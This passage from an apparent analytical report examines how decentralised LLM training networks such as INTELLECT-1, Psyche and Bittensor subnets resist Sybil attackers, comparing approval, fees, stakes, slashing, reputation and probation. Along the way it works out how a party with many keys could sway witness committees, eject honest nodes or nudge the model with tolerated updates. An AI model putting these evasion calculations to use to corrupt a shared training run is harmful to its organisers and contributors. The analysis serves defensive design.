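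A group of nodes could also do harm by leaving together. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any node that had been silent for six seconds. This dealt with crashes, and the run coped with occasional departures. When four nodes were lost at once, Prime Intellect went back to a checkpoint. Jaghouar and colleagues describe this as a rare failure, but a party with four nodes could have caused it by switching them off, and no test of its updates would have given warning.

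These were sensible choices for a run whose machines might crash but whose operators were honest. Prime Intellect had to make sure that the operators were honest.

### How Psyche divides the work

Nous Research announced Psyche in January 2025 with more ambitious aims. The documentation of Psyche describes a system for collaboration between "untrusted parties". The coordinator is a program on Solana, a public blockchain, which stores the list of participants and moves each run from one phase to the next. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* sets out how a run proceeds in epochs of, for example, 500 training steps:

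1. The coordinator waits until a minimum number of clients, the contributors' nodes, have connected.
2. The clients download the current model, either from Hugging Face or from one another.
3. In each step, the coordinator publishes a random seed that determines which data each client trains on. The clients train and share their compressed results.
4. Randomly chosen clients act as witnesses. They record which results they have received and send a summary to the coordinator.
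5. If enough witnesses have reported, the next step begins. When the epoch ends, or if too few witnesses report or too few clients remain, some clients save the model and the run goes back to waiting.

Clients can join or leave between epochs, so the owner of an idle machine can contribute it for a while and withdraw it when better-paid work comes along. Nous Research expects this to lower the cost of training.

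The witness's summary is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. For each result received, a few fixed formulas pick positions in the row, and the witness sets the bits there to 1. To find out whether a result arrived, the coordinator checks the positions for that result. If any bit is still 0, the result never arrived. If all are 1, it almost certainly did, although other results may have set the same bits by chance. A Bloom filter can only show that a result arrived, not that honest training produced it, although Nous Research lists "correctness" among the things witnesses verify.

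Psyche's design has some clients repeat the work of others so that their results can be compared. The comparison can't be exact, because two identical chips may round the same calculation differently, and these differences accumulate over billions of operations. Psyche's compression method, DisTrO, adds more variation because it sends only the most important parts of each update, and the selection depends slightly on the client's own copy of the model.

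Nous Research therefore wants to accept results that fall within the range it observes among honest clients. It considers three measures and points out a weakness in each. The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap, but an attacker could shuffle the elements without changing it. The Manhattan distance measures the total difference in values, but it might miss changes that offset one another. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two results differ, but on its own may miss some rearrangements. An attacker would find it harder to satisfy all three at once.

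Choosing the accepted range is harder than choosing the measures. The network rejects honest work if the range is too narrow, but if it is too wide, an attacker can nudge the model in the same direction at every step while staying within it. Nous Research writes that only experiments can show how much influence an attacker could gain this way, and that a practical implementation of verification is "still an open problem". *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, a post by LambdaClass, which helps develop Psyche, also describes the measures as still under exploration.

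### Where keys act as votes

Parts of this design depend on how many clients agree, and so on how many keys each party has. Iroh's *Use Case*, a page from the supplier of Psyche's networking software, puts the size of Psyche's training runs at 30 to 50 nodes. If 40 honest clients take part and an attacker gets 17 keys accepted, the attacker holds 30 percent of the 57 keys.

If the coordinator draws five witnesses, the attacker has a majority in about 15 percent of draws, by the committee formula given earlier. With a new draw at each step, a 500-step epoch would contain about 75 committees with a hostile majority. Psyche's actual committees may be larger or smaller. Hostile witnesses could vouch for results that nobody received. They could also withhold their reports, so that the quorum fails and training stops.

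In the health checks, a client that receives nothing from another client reports this to the coordinator, which removes the silent client after enough reports. The rule is meant for crashed machines, but an attacker with enough keys might use it to report honest clients that are working normally. Removing ten of them would raise the attacker's share from 30 to 36 percent. Whether that is possible depends on how many reports the coordinator requires and whether it compares them with the witnesses' records.

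Duplicated work has the same weakness that Douceur described for jobs given to several machines. If the attacker submits a false result under one key and the coordinator picks another client at random to repeat the work, the attacker also owns that client 29 percent of the time, and the two false results will match. Otherwise the results will differ, but that doesn't show which client is at fault, so a third client has to repeat the work and the coordinator accepts the majority result.

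In some runs, the training results are close to being votes. Psyche has an option that makes clients send only the sign of each number, plus or minus, and its position in the model. Every client can then only push up or down, so none can control the average with one enormous number. Nous Research introduced this option to reduce the results to less than a third of their previous size, and doesn't present it as a defence. It protects a run only if honest clients reject results in any other format.

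In such a run, an attacker would need many keys to do as much damage as one hostile node could have done in INTELLECT-1, so the rule for handing out keys matters much more.

### Who may join a Psyche run

Nous Research restricted entry to Psyche while verification remained unfinished. It planned to screen providers in a "centralized (trusted) environment" on the testnet, the trial version of the network, and to move to permissionless entry "over time". Those who wanted to take part had to get in touch by email. The blockchain allows this kind of screening, since a public program can enforce a list of approved keys as easily as any other rule.

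The restriction seems to apply to each run rather than to the whole network. Nous Research writes that "any participant or a subset of trusted actors" can train a model on Psyche. According to the cloud company Spheron, a node identifies itself with a Solana wallet key and must meet the authorisation requirements of the run it wants to join. One organiser could therefore require approval for its run while another lets anyone join a run on the same network.

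An authorised key shows that somebody received permission, but not who is using the key now. In a run without authorisation, only hardware would limit how many keys an attacker could use, because nodes in Psyche are expected to deliver their work within a reasonable time. But without working verification, a node could deliver something quickly without having trained at all.

The first large run on Psyche was Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters that Nous Research planned to train on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text, typically a few letters long). Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called it the largest distributed pre-training run up to then, by both model size and amount of data, but did not state how many of the 20 trillion tokens the model had seen. The later Covenant-72B run trained a larger model.

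After Consilience, Nous Research moved to training several models in parallel. Some were experiments to find the best mixture of training data. Another was a version of Hermes 4, part of the company's own line of models, based on a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. The company stressed that Psyche coordinates these runs through the blockchain with "no human intermediary", but this describes how a run operates once it has started. The company did not announce in the post that it would stop screening contributors.

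Psyche's large runs have probably stayed closed to uninvited contributors, although the evidence is thin. In 2026, Lidin and colleagues still classed Psyche with INTELLECT-1 as a system with whitelisted participants. An October 2025 thread on the Nous Research forum was about the odds of contributing meaningfully with a new home computer. A smaller run may have been open to everyone without attracting much notice.

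### The case for approval

Approval makes most sense when nobody can check the work reliably, as was the case in both projects. Without reliable checks, a run can't fairly reward good contributors or penalise bad ones, and an attacker may need few more resources to use many keys than to use one. The organiser can still investigate who somebody is in ways that software with access only to keys can't, such as looking at payments, speaking to applicants, and noticing that two nicknames arrived on the same day with the same questions.

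Approval also takes little work at this scale. Prime Intellect had to accept 30 contributors over about six weeks, which is less than one decision a day. If a run instead had a second client repeat every piece of training, half of its computing power would go into checking. Repeating one piece in ten would take up 9 percent. Approval uses no chip time, so a project short of chips has good reason to prefer it.

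An organiser can also loosen the rule later. Nous Research planned to begin with screened providers, learn what honest results look like, and then admit strangers. That order is sensible because the range of acceptable results has to be measured on clients known to be honest. Measuring it in an open run would let attackers widen it from the start.

INTELLECT-1 shows that approval can work in practice. The run trained on a trillion tokens, and its chips spent between 83 and 96 percent of the time computing rather than communicating. Jaghouar and colleagues report no sabotage, but this is weak evidence that approval kept attackers out, because nobody is known to have attempted any and an attacker had little to gain from a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect was going to give away.

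### Objections and replies

Approval gives one company control over who may take part. This is awkward for Psyche, because Nous Research presents it as a way to take control of AI development away from a few corporations. The company also describes the network as resistant to censorship, which can be true of the blockchain that keeps the records but not of a run whose organiser can refuse anyone or be pressured to do so.

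A defender of approval can reply that the organiser already chooses the model, the data and the software, so choosing the contributors only extends control it already has. Prime Intellect and Nous Research also publish their code, so people they turn away can start their own run. This is a fair answer for a group with hardware, but it offers little to someone with a single graphics card, who needs other people's runs to contribute. Publishing the acceptance criteria would help, as would letting several organisations share the decision.

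Critics also argue that approval keeps runs small. Jaghouar and colleagues hope that pooled computing will one day exceed any data centre, and they point to Bitcoin, whose network grew to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. An eight-H100 machine draws roughly ten kilowatts, so a training network of that size would have about a million machines, too many for an organiser to interview every owner.

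But an organiser doesn't have to vet every machine separately. A single approval, of Arcee, brought in enough computing power to run a node for six weeks, and approving a large data centre could bring in thousands of nodes. Hardware requirements also help explain why these runs had so few participants. INTELLECT-1 used machines with eight H100s, and Nous Research designed Consilience to fit on a single data-centre server. Both are far more than most people have at home, and removing the approval requirement would not have changed that. Prime Intellect's later run, INTELLECT-2, did admit strangers, but it had them generate rollouts, which are easier to check than pseudo-gradients.

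Having few participants is also a risk, because each approved place is worth more to an attacker. If a run has 14 honest nodes, an attacker needs 14 additional keys to make up half of the total, but only seven if they buy or steal existing keys, because each one also removes an honest contributor.

How easily someone can sell a place in the run depends on what the organiser approved. A company that sells its access risks its contracts and reputation, while someone approved under a nickname risks only the nickname. Credentials that expire quickly limit what a thief can do, but they don't stop a willing seller, who can renew them for the buyer. Tying a key to an account, as Pluralis does, doesn't help if the seller hands over both. If the organiser runs every machine, contributors have no access to sell, but an attacker who breaks into the organiser's systems may gain control of all the nodes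 at once.

The organiser can also misjudge someone, or accept an honest contributor who later turns hostile. In the hospital study, the median limited the damage from such insiders, but INTELLECT-1 took only a plain average of what approved contributors sent. If sponsors did operate their own nodes, Prime Intellect had to judge every sponsor correctly.

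## Registration fees, stakes and slashing

An organiser that can't vet strangers, or doesn't want to, can charge them instead. A registration fee is a non-refundable payment for an identity. A stake is a deposit that a participant gets back if it follows the rules. Slashing means taking part or all of a stake as a penalty.

An attacker who registers $k$ identities pays $k$ fees. Once paid, a fee gives the attacker no reason to behave well, because the money is gone either way. A stake only ties money up. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a $1,000 stake costs its owner about $8 a month. An attacker who wanted to outnumber 20 honest identities nine to one would need 180 identities, which would tie up $180,000 but cost only about $1,500 a month in interest. With slashing, the attacker loses staked money for misconduct, provided that someone detects the misconduct and traces it to the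 right key.

Registration fees work best where a second identity earns little. *LLM pretraining* (Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors for computing work. Each contributor submitted a complete model, and the best one received over 95 percent of the reward. Since only one model could win, running several identities brought no economy of scale. In a run that averages updates, each extra identity can add influence, so a contributor can buy more influence by paying more fees.

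### When a stake deters cheating

Suppose that a contributor saves $g$ by faking a piece of work. The run catches the fake with probability $p$ and then takes the stake $S$. If the contributor saves nothing when caught, cheating pays while

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,S, \qquad\text{that is, while}\qquad S < \frac{1-p}{p}\,g .$$

With $g$ = \$5 and $p$ = 0.1, the stake must exceed \$45. If the run catches only one fake in a hundred, the stake must exceed \$495.

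The same threshold applies to a contributor that keeps cheating until the run expels it. At $p$ = 0.1, it submits nine undetected fakes on average, which saves it $45. Expulsion also costs it the fee for a new identity and any honest earnings it would have made under the old one, so a run that pays well can require a smaller stake.

This calculation assumes that the attacker wants money, that the run can detect faked work, and that whoever imposes the penalty is independent of the parties.

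### Saboteurs

A $45 stake is a small expense to a saboteur for whom ruining the run is worth $10,000, and the penalty may come after the damage. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), who introduced Gauntlet in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, acknowledge that one oversized update could disrupt the aggregation before the validators reduce its sender's weight.

One remedy is to scale every update to the same length, so that a saboteur has to pay for more keys to gain more influence. But a stake large enough to deter free-riding may be far too small to deter sabotage. At $45 per key, a saboteur could stake $900 for 20 keys and make up half of a run with 20 honest contributors.

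### Detection and false accusations

The Ethereum blockchain slashes validators for breaking specific rules, such as by casting two different votes for the same checkpoint, an example from eth2book's technical guide, *Part 2*. The two signed votes prove the offence, whereas faked training usually leaves no such proof. EO's *On-chain-Subjective Slashing Framework* concerns a similar problem in networks that supply outside data to blockchains, where it is debatable whether a fault occurred. EO therefore requires reliable detection before slashing. Psyche lacked reliable detection for pseudo-gradients. Rollouts are easier to check, which made slashing more practical in INTELLECT-2.

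Even a good check will sometimes fail honest work. If it does so 0.1 percent of the time, an honest node will be slashed once on average over 1,000 checks, and has a 63 percent chance of being slashed at least once. In INTELLECT-1, where a round took roughly 40 minutes, a node checked every round would have reached 1,000 checks in four weeks.

The average cost to honest contributors can still be small. Suppose the run checks one piece of work in ten, always recognises a fake and sets the stake at $45. An honest contributor then loses about half a cent per piece to false accusations. If the run checks one piece in a hundred and raises the stake to $495, the average loss is almost the same, but individual losses are rarer and much larger. A company with a thousand machines can absorb them more easily than someone with one graphics card. In *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, a16z crypto, an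 investor that generally favours slashing, calls disproportionate losses from honest mistakes the main objection to the practice.

Requiring two failures before slashing would cut the error rate to one in a million if the errors were independent, but they may not be. An unusual graphics card might round its calculations differently every time, causing an honest contributor to fail both checks.

Appeals can catch some of these cases. On Tangle, a network whose operators post deposits, an accused operator can dispute a slash and an administrator can cancel it. If the administrator does nothing before the deadline, the slash goes ahead. This protects honest operators only if the administrator is fair and attentive, so it requires some of the trust that open entry was supposed to make unnecessary.

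### Who decides on the penalty

Under the Flow blockchain's slashing rules, more than two thirds of the staked consensus nodes must agree that a violation took place. A party that controls a third of those nodes could therefore block any penalty against itself, and with more than two thirds it could penalize anyone.

Financial rewards can also bias whoever judges an offence. Ethereum rewards validators for reporting offences, which is fairly safe because they must supply proof. Paying validators of a training run for each contributor they convict would be much riskier, since an accusation might rest on scores the validators themselves assigned.

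### One stake, unlimited work

A stake per identity can fail even if detection works, because a contributor's savings grow with the number of fakes it submits while its loss is capped at the stake. Suppose the stake is $50, slightly above the threshold in the earlier example, and a contributor may submit any number of pieces before the results of the checks arrive. With one fake, it loses 50 cents on average. With ten, it saves $45 on average and has a 65 percent chance of losing the stake, for an expected profit of about $12. With a hundred, it will almost certainly lose the stake but still come out about $400 ahead.

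This attacker would rather have one key than many, because each extra key needs another stake. The organiser can limit the work each key may do, withhold payment until the checks are complete, or make the stake proportional to the work. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* describes a proportional stake for a marketplace in computing power. A contributor deposits 25 tokens per machine, and validators give a score of zero to anyone who has deposited too little. The validators have to count the machines themselves, because a contributor could otherwise declare one machine and run ten.

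### Splitting a stake to protect it

In other systems, participants can gain by dividing a stake among several keys. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) studies restaking, in which participants pledge the same stake to several blockchain services at once. An attack on a service requires a certain share of the stake pledged to that service. Chitra and colleagues distinguish two types of Sybil attack. In Type I, only one of the attacker's identities takes part, and the stakes of the others remain safe. In Type II, several identities take part.

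They compare two ways of taking only part of an attacker's stake. The marginal rule calculates by how much the attackers' combined stake exceeds what the attack required, and lets each identity keep that amount. The multiplicative rule takes the same fraction from every attacking identity. For example, an attacker might have a stake of 150 when the attack requires 100:

| Penalty | One key with 150 | Attack with 100, keep 50 aside | Attack with two keys of 75 |
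|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stake | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Marginal | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Multiplicative | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Taking the whole stake allows Type I attacks. The marginal rule prevents them but allows Type II attacks, because each key receives the deduction of 50 separately. The multiplicative rule always resists Type II. It also resists Type I when the attack targets a single service and the attackers share the proceeds in proportion to their stakes. With two services, it resists Type I only if the proceeds are large enough. In one example, an attacker with a stake of 1.5 reduced its penalty from 1.398 to 1.36 by keeping 0.1 out of the attack, while its two accomplices paid more.

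Chitra and colleagues prove that no slashing rule can remove the incentive for both types of Sybil attack in every situation if it meets three conditions. Splitting a stake among identities that behave alike must not change the total penalty. The penalty must reduce the attackers' remaining stake to the threshold for an attack, and it can't be negative or exceed the stake. Requiring approval for new identities limits Type II attacks, but the theorem still applies. Even so, a particular network may be safe. In a random network of similar services, splitting a stake lowered the chance of a successful attack, but it could raise that chance when some services had higher thresholds than others.

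The theorem doesn't apply directly to training, where an attacker gains influence through its updates and usually deposits a stake for only one run, but both types of attack have counterparts there. A party with ten keys can cheat with one and risk only that key's stake, so a training run can't count on the other nine stakes as a deterrent. Polkadot, another blockchain, likewise treats each validator node as a separate entity even if one operator runs several.

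Any leniency that a run grants to each key creates the counterpart of Type II. Forgiving a first failure protects honest contributors from false accusations, but it also gives a party with fifty keys fifty free attempts. Ethereum, by contrast, penalizes isolated offences lightly and imposes severe penalties when many validators offend within a short time. In a training run, this approach would penalize fifty keys cheating together, but it could also penalize honest contributors who had all installed the same faulty software.

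### How Bittensor charges for entry

Bittensor consists of subnets that each pay for a different kind of work, and Lidin and colleagues ran Gauntlet on one of them. To join a subnet, a contributor (a "miner") pays a fee in the network's currency, TAO. According to Bittensor's *Registration burn*, each registration multiplies the fee by 1.26, and the fee halves every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. By default, it stays between 0.0005 and 100 TAO. The subnet's owner can change all these settings.

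If the fee starts at 1 TAO, three contributors in quick succession pay 1, 1.26 and 1.59 TAO, and the next would pay 2. After 72 minutes without a registration, the fee returns to 1, so it stays level if one identity registers every 24 minutes. The rising fee makes it expensive to register many keys quickly, but it does little to stop a patient attacker. An attacker that registers 20 keys at once pays 387 times the starting fee in total, unless the fee reaches its ceiling. If it spreads them over about eight hours and nobody else registers, it pays only 20 times the starting fee.

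On a busy subnet, competition pushes the registration fee towards what a place is worth to the next contributor. On a subnet without applicants, the fee stays at its minimum, so it is cheap to enter an unpopular run many times.

According to Bittensor's *Mining*, a subnet has 256 places by default, and each key can hold only one. When all the places are full, a new registration removes the identity with the lowest earnings. New identities are protected from removal for 4,096 blocks, about 13.7 hours, though many subnets set a longer period. If every identity is still protected, the new registration removes the lowest earner anyway.

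This protection gives honest newcomers time to earn something, but an attacker can also use it to hold places with idle keys. By registering a key every 24 minutes, at a cost of 60 fees a day, an attacker could keep about 34 idle keys protected at any time. These would fill 13 percent of the places and push out the honest contributors who earn least. Longer protection would let the attacker occupy more places. Where validators score the work, idle keys have no influence on the model.

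### A deposit released by work

The fee can't influence what contributors do after they register, so Bittensor has added an optional deposit. It is off by default, according to *Miner collateral*, a guide from Taostats, a site that tracks the network. A subnet can turn up to 95 percent of the registration price into a deposit. The contributor can't withdraw it, but each token they earn releases a set amount of it. If the subnet removes a contributor to make room, the deposit stays frozen and counts towards the price when the same key registers again.

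Validators punish a cheating key by no longer scoring it. The key then earns nothing, so its deposit stays frozen. This has much the same effect as slashing, but validators can reverse it by scoring the key again, which helps when an accusation is false. Nobody receives the frozen deposit, so nobody gains from an unjust penalty. The deposit is in the subnet's own token, so an attack that lowers the token's price also devalues the attacker's deposit.

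Bittensor illustrates the scheme with a contributor who sells trading signals. The signals look excellent until the strategy collapses, but by then the contributor has earned 80 TAO and can start again under a new key. With a 10 TAO fee, the contributor makes a profit of 70 TAO each time. Bittensor suggests splitting the 10 TAO into a fee of 1 TAO and a deposit of 9 TAO, and releasing 0.2 TAO of the deposit for each TAO earned. The contributor would then need to earn 8.3 TAO before detection to break even.

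But this cheat earns 80 TAO. It recovers the whole deposit after earning 45 and makes a profit of 79 TAO, nine more than before. At the same price, a deposit that contributors earn back through work can never deter a cheat more than a fee does. It does let the subnet charge more without driving honest contributors away. If the subnet's token is worth 1 TAO, a total price above 96 TAO would make this scheme unprofitable, and an honest contributor would permanently lose only about 10 TAO of that. A fee alone would have to exceed 80 TAO to have the same effect. Taostats notes that subnets wanting deposits deliberately set a higher registration price.

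### The validator's stake

Apart from this optional deposit, Bittensor requires no stake from contributors. Validators need stake because it determines how much their scores count. According to Bittensor's *Validating*, the identities with the most stake, up to 128 by default, can score contributors on a subnet. They need the equivalent of about 1,000 TAO for their scores to count and, by a community rule of thumb, 20,000 or more to earn competitive returns. Others can lend their stake to a validator. Since votes are proportional to stake, splitting it among several keys doesn't increase the total vote, and any key that falls below the minimum loses its vote.

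Lidin and colleagues describe this stake as "placed at risk" and write that validators face penalties for dishonest or faulty behaviour. Bittensor says there is no slashing on the blockchain, though it says this in a passage about contributors' deposits. The penalties it describes for validators reduce their income. For example, a validator that loses its permit stops earning and has to rebuild its claim to future rewards. The deterrence formula would therefore need the value of that lost income in place of $S$.

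Validators also have a reason to copy one another's scores. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* rewards them for agreeing with one another, weighted by stake. By default, Bittensor also ignores any part of a score above the stake-weighted median when it calculates a validator's claim to future rewards. Some validators used to skip the evaluation and submit the median of the scores that others had published, and they earned more per token than the honest validators they copied. Subnets can now keep scores encrypted for a while so that copiers only have old ones, but this doesn't help when the rankings barely change. Matching scores may therefore still come from a single evaluation that other validators copied.

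### Is money a fairer gate?

A registration fee is the same for everyone, and contributors don't have to know the organiser or give a name. Lidin and colleagues stress that users could join their run "without needing approval, coordination, or identification". Someone whom Prime Intellect or Nous Research would have turned away could pay the fee and start work. An organiser can't quietly refuse a person it dislikes, although the owner of a subnet can raise the minimum fee for everyone.

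The main objection is that requiring money favours the rich and hinders wealthy attackers least. A $45 fee means little to a company, and it is the same for a key backed by eight H100s as for one backed by a single home computer. Rangwala and colleagues raise a related concern that participants with large stakes but poor data could dominate blockchains that select validators by stake. According to Tensor Wiki, Bittensor contributors could once solve a computing puzzle instead of paying, but a puzzle favours whoever has the most computing power.

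This objection is weaker for small fees, since contributors already need expensive hardware. But a fee that someone with one graphics card can easily afford won't stop an attacker who wants twenty keys. A deposit that contributors earn back by doing work is more effective, because it can be large and still cost honest contributors little, though they still need the money up front.

An organiser could let newcomers build up the deposit from their pay. Bittensor already lets contributors set a minimum deposit above what they have locked, and diverts their earnings into the deposit until it reaches that minimum. A newcomer could start with a small deposit and a small amount of work, and take on more work as the deposit grew.

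## Reputation and probation for newcomers

Reputation is a record, tied to an identity, that affects how a run treats that identity's future work. A contributor with a good record might, for example, get more weight in the average or permission to check other people's work. A run that lets a contributor's deposit and workload grow together already relies on such a record.

A contributor that misbehaves can lose its reputation, much as it can lose a stake. But a contributor that leaves can withdraw its stake, and it can't get back the work it put into building a good record. Contributors can also abandon a bad record by switching to a new key, sell a good record together with its key, or build up a good record in order to misuse it later.

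### Whitewashing and the price of being new

Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, use the term whitewashing for discarding an identity and acquiring a new one to escape the consequences of bad behaviour. Whitewashing limits how hard a run can punish anyone. Suppose that an established identity can expect to earn $V$ over the rest of the run, a new one can expect $V_0$, and registering costs $c$. A contributor who is caught cheating can always start again, so the most it can lose is

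$$V - V_0 + c .$$

If keys are free and newcomers get the same treatment as everyone else, the loss is zero.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines how well strangers can cooperate under these conditions. In each period of its model, players from a large population are paired at random. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up the history of every name, and in each period some players leave and new ones replace them.

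With permanent names, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous period. When new names are free, this rule encourages players to cheat every time and return as newcomers. One solution is to impose dues on newcomers by having veterans cheat them some of the time. Newcomers accept this because they will soon be veterans, and anyone who cheats out of turn faces the dues again. If a tenth of the players leave each period, veterans need to cheat in about 58 percent of their meetings with newcomers, and the average payoff is about 5 percent below that of full cooperation.

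Dues are hard on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Veterans could instead mistreat newcomers only after a period in which somebody misbehaved, but in a large population somebody presses the wrong key or loses a connection in almost every period. Friedman and Resnick proved that, with such occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than dues.

They also found that dues are less wasteful if veterans gain what newcomers lose. The organiser of a training run could apply this by using newcomers' work without paying for it, which would deter free-riders. But an organiser who fears sabotage has to keep unproven work out of the model, which wastes part of the newcomers' effort.

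Friedman and Resnick instead propose giving each person a single untraceable pseudonym in each community, much like the personhood credentials described earlier. Members could then trust newcomers from the start.

Contributors may also sell their names instead of abandoning them. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis in which owners have a reason to behave well to the end because they can sell a good name when they leave. But in a training run, the buyer may be an attacker who wants to skip the probation for newcomers.

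### Endorsements need a trusted starting point

Some reputation systems let participants endorse one another and use a formula to turn the endorsements into scores. The formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of endorsements, so that renaming the participants doesn't change the scores. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) shows that no symmetric formula can be Sybil-proof, but that certain asymmetric ones can.

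The result assumes that an attacker can create any number of identities and any endorsements among them, but can't make honest participants endorse them. It also excludes formulas that give everyone the same score. A small example shows why symmetry fails. Suppose Ben and Cara endorse Ana, Ana endorses Ben, and Ana has the highest score. An attacker creates three keys and has them endorse one another in the same way. The graph now consists of two identical halves, and a symmetric formula uses only the pattern of endorsements, so it has to give the attacker's copy of Ana the same score as Ana.

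An asymmetric formula can start from a node that someone already trusts and measure how much trust flows from there to every other node. Suppose the trusted node gives Ana 3 units of trust and Ben 2, and Ana and Ben each give the attacker 1. At most 2 units can reach the attacker. If the attacker creates ten more keys and has them endorse one another with a million units each, any trust they receive still has to pass through the two links from Ana and Ben, so no key can score more than 2.

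But each of the ten keys may score 2 when scored alone, for a total of 20. If a run gave each key influence in proportion to its score, the attacker would still gain by splitting. To prevent this, the run would have to calculate the flow to all the keys together, which is again 2. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks, and concluded that resistance there requires stricter conditions than Cheng and Friedman's.

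Someone also has to choose the trusted node. If it belongs to the organiser, the run again relies on an authority, though one that vouches for only a few participants. Participants can also be wrong about whom they endorse. A run can avoid relying on opinions if it can check contributors' work directly.

### Probation

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) gave an early account of how strangers could earn trust during training. In its method, a fixed group of participants starts with the same public data. A public random seed determines which examples each participant uses at each step, so anyone can repeat anyone else's calculation. Before averaging, each participant publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that would change if the gradient did. The participants then jointly and randomly choose validators to recompute other participants'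 gradients. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation and bans whichever side was wrong. A robust aggregation rule also limits how far a bad gradient can move the model in one step.

To let new participants join midway, Gorbunov and colleagues added a probation period:

1. A newcomer starts with an empty public record. It computes gradients like everyone else, but the others leave them out of the average, and it can't check anyone's work.
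2. At each step it signs the hash of its gradient and adds it to the record.
3. Randomly chosen validators recompute some of these gradients and ban the newcomer if one doesn't match.
4. After $T$ approvals without a gap in the record, the newcomer becomes trusted and its gradients count.
5. It has to continue the record from then on. One missing or false entry leads to a ban.

A run may have at most half as many newcomers on probation as trusted participants, and the rest wait in a queue.

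Probation makes it pointless to spread one machine over several keys. Suppose an attacker divides a graphics card equally between two keys, so that each does real work in half of its steps and fakes the rest. With $T = 10$, each key has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, and the chance that both pass is about one in a million. If one key gets a share $p$ of the card and the other gets the rest, the expected number of trusted keys is $p^T + (1-p)^T$. That is 0.002 for an equal split, but 1 if the attacker uses the whole card for one key.

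An attacker's share of the trusted identities should therefore roughly match its share of the computing power. Gorbunov and colleagues offer this only as a heuristic, without a proof. Their convergence proofs apply only to a fixed group, and several assume that attackers make up no more than about 15 percent of it. The heuristic also requires attackers to have somewhat less than half of the computing power, because an attacker who has to check one of its keys with another can approve the work without repeating it and use the time saved to support extra keys.

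Two further assumptions matter for large language models. The first is that nobody can copy or reuse a gradient, which the public seeds are meant to ensure. The second is that honest recalculations match exactly, because a hash changes completely if a single number differs. The rounding differences that Psyche has to tolerate would therefore get honest newcomers banned. A validator would also have to repeat 38 minutes of work on eight H100s to check a single pseudo-gradient in a run like INTELLECT-1.

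### What probation costs

The length of probation depends on how often the run checks work. If a run has 40-minute rounds, checks one piece of work in ten, and requires ten approvals, a newcomer needs about 100 rounds, or 67 hours, to finish probation. That would be 6 percent of a run as long as INTELLECT-1, but a volunteer who can lend a machine for only one week would spend 40 percent of that week on probation.

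An attacker who wants 20 identities, to match the number of honest contributors, would need about 1,330 machine-hours if all 20 could go through probation at once. But the limit on newcomers allows only ten at first, so the other ten have to wait until those pass, and the first ten have to keep training in the meantime. This takes about five and a half days and 2,000 machine-hours, although a third of those hours are work by trusted keys, which the run might pay for.

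| | Time until all are trusted | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One honest newcomer | 2.8 days | 67 |
| Attacker with 20 identities, all at once | 2.8 days | 1,330 |
| Attacker with 20 identities, ten at a time | 5.6 days | 2,000 |

An attacker therefore needs at least as much machine time per identity as an honest newcomer, but not much more. Raising $T$ increases the time for both in the same proportion. The 67 machine-hours needed to earn trust also set a rough ceiling on what a trusted key is worth to a buyer, who would pay more than those hours cost only to save time.

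The queue creates another weakness if keys are free. A key can submit made-up work, which takes almost no computing power, and hold a place on probation for about ten rounds before anyone checks it. If an attacker put a thousand such keys in the queue, the run would reject about one per round, and an honest newcomer behind them would wait about four weeks. Probation therefore works better with a registration fee, which would make this attack expensive.

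Gorbunov and colleagues' rule about gaps would also penalize contributors who use home computers. Pluralis-8B had about two arrivals per contributor node, so if each interruption had led to a ban, the average node would have gone through probation about twice.

### Reputation as a weight

Work since 2021 has replaced the sharp line between newcomers and trusted participants with a gradual score. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* uses one score for choosing participants, weighting their updates and counting their votes on whether to accept a new model. After each round, at least three evaluators test whether a participant's update improves the model on different parts of a public set of examples, and the majority decides whether it counts as a success or a failure. The reputation is

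$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta},$$

where $\alpha$ counts successes and $\beta$ failures. Both counts start at 1, so a newcomer has a reputation of 0.5. Before each new result, the system multiplies both by 0.95, which makes old results fade.

In the experiments, honest participants' reputation scores rose above 0.85 and unreliable participants' scores fell below 0.40, but only after about 50 rounds. Until then, the method performed about as well as plain averaging. The low scores are puzzling because the unreliable participants failed only 40 percent of the time, which should have put them near 0.6 under the formula.

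A starting reputation of 0.5 is high enough that an unreliable participant at 0.40 can improve its standing by switching to a new key, which is the incentive that dues are supposed to remove. A new identity must wait 100 cycles before it may coordinate aggregation or take part in the most important votes, but its updates enter the average immediately, with about 59 percent of the weight of an established participant's if both have the same amount of data. Matching the weight of 100 established contributors would therefore take 170 new keys, compared with 100 under a plain average. Under Gorbunov and colleagues' probation, new keys would have no weight.

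The experiments trained a small image classifier on 1,000 cloud machines in nine regions, 200 of them with graphics cards. When a fifth of the participants reversed their updates, the classifier reached 72.6 percent accuracy. FLTrust, which relies on a central server with its own trusted data, reached 73.1 percent, and the best decentralised alternative, BALANCE, reached 71.4 percent. These figures come from single runs, so the small differences mean little. Choosing participants by reputation had a clearer effect. When a fifth of the candidates were unreliable, 91.9 percent of rounds succeeded, compared with 71.8 percent when participants were chosen at random.

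The Sybil test concerned votes. Up to 300 new identities joined 1,000 honest nodes, and the measure was how often the network made the right decision about accepting a model:

| How votes counted | Correct decisions with 300 Sybils |
|---|---|
| By reputation | 84.2% |
| Equally, after a computing puzzle for each new identity | 62.8% |
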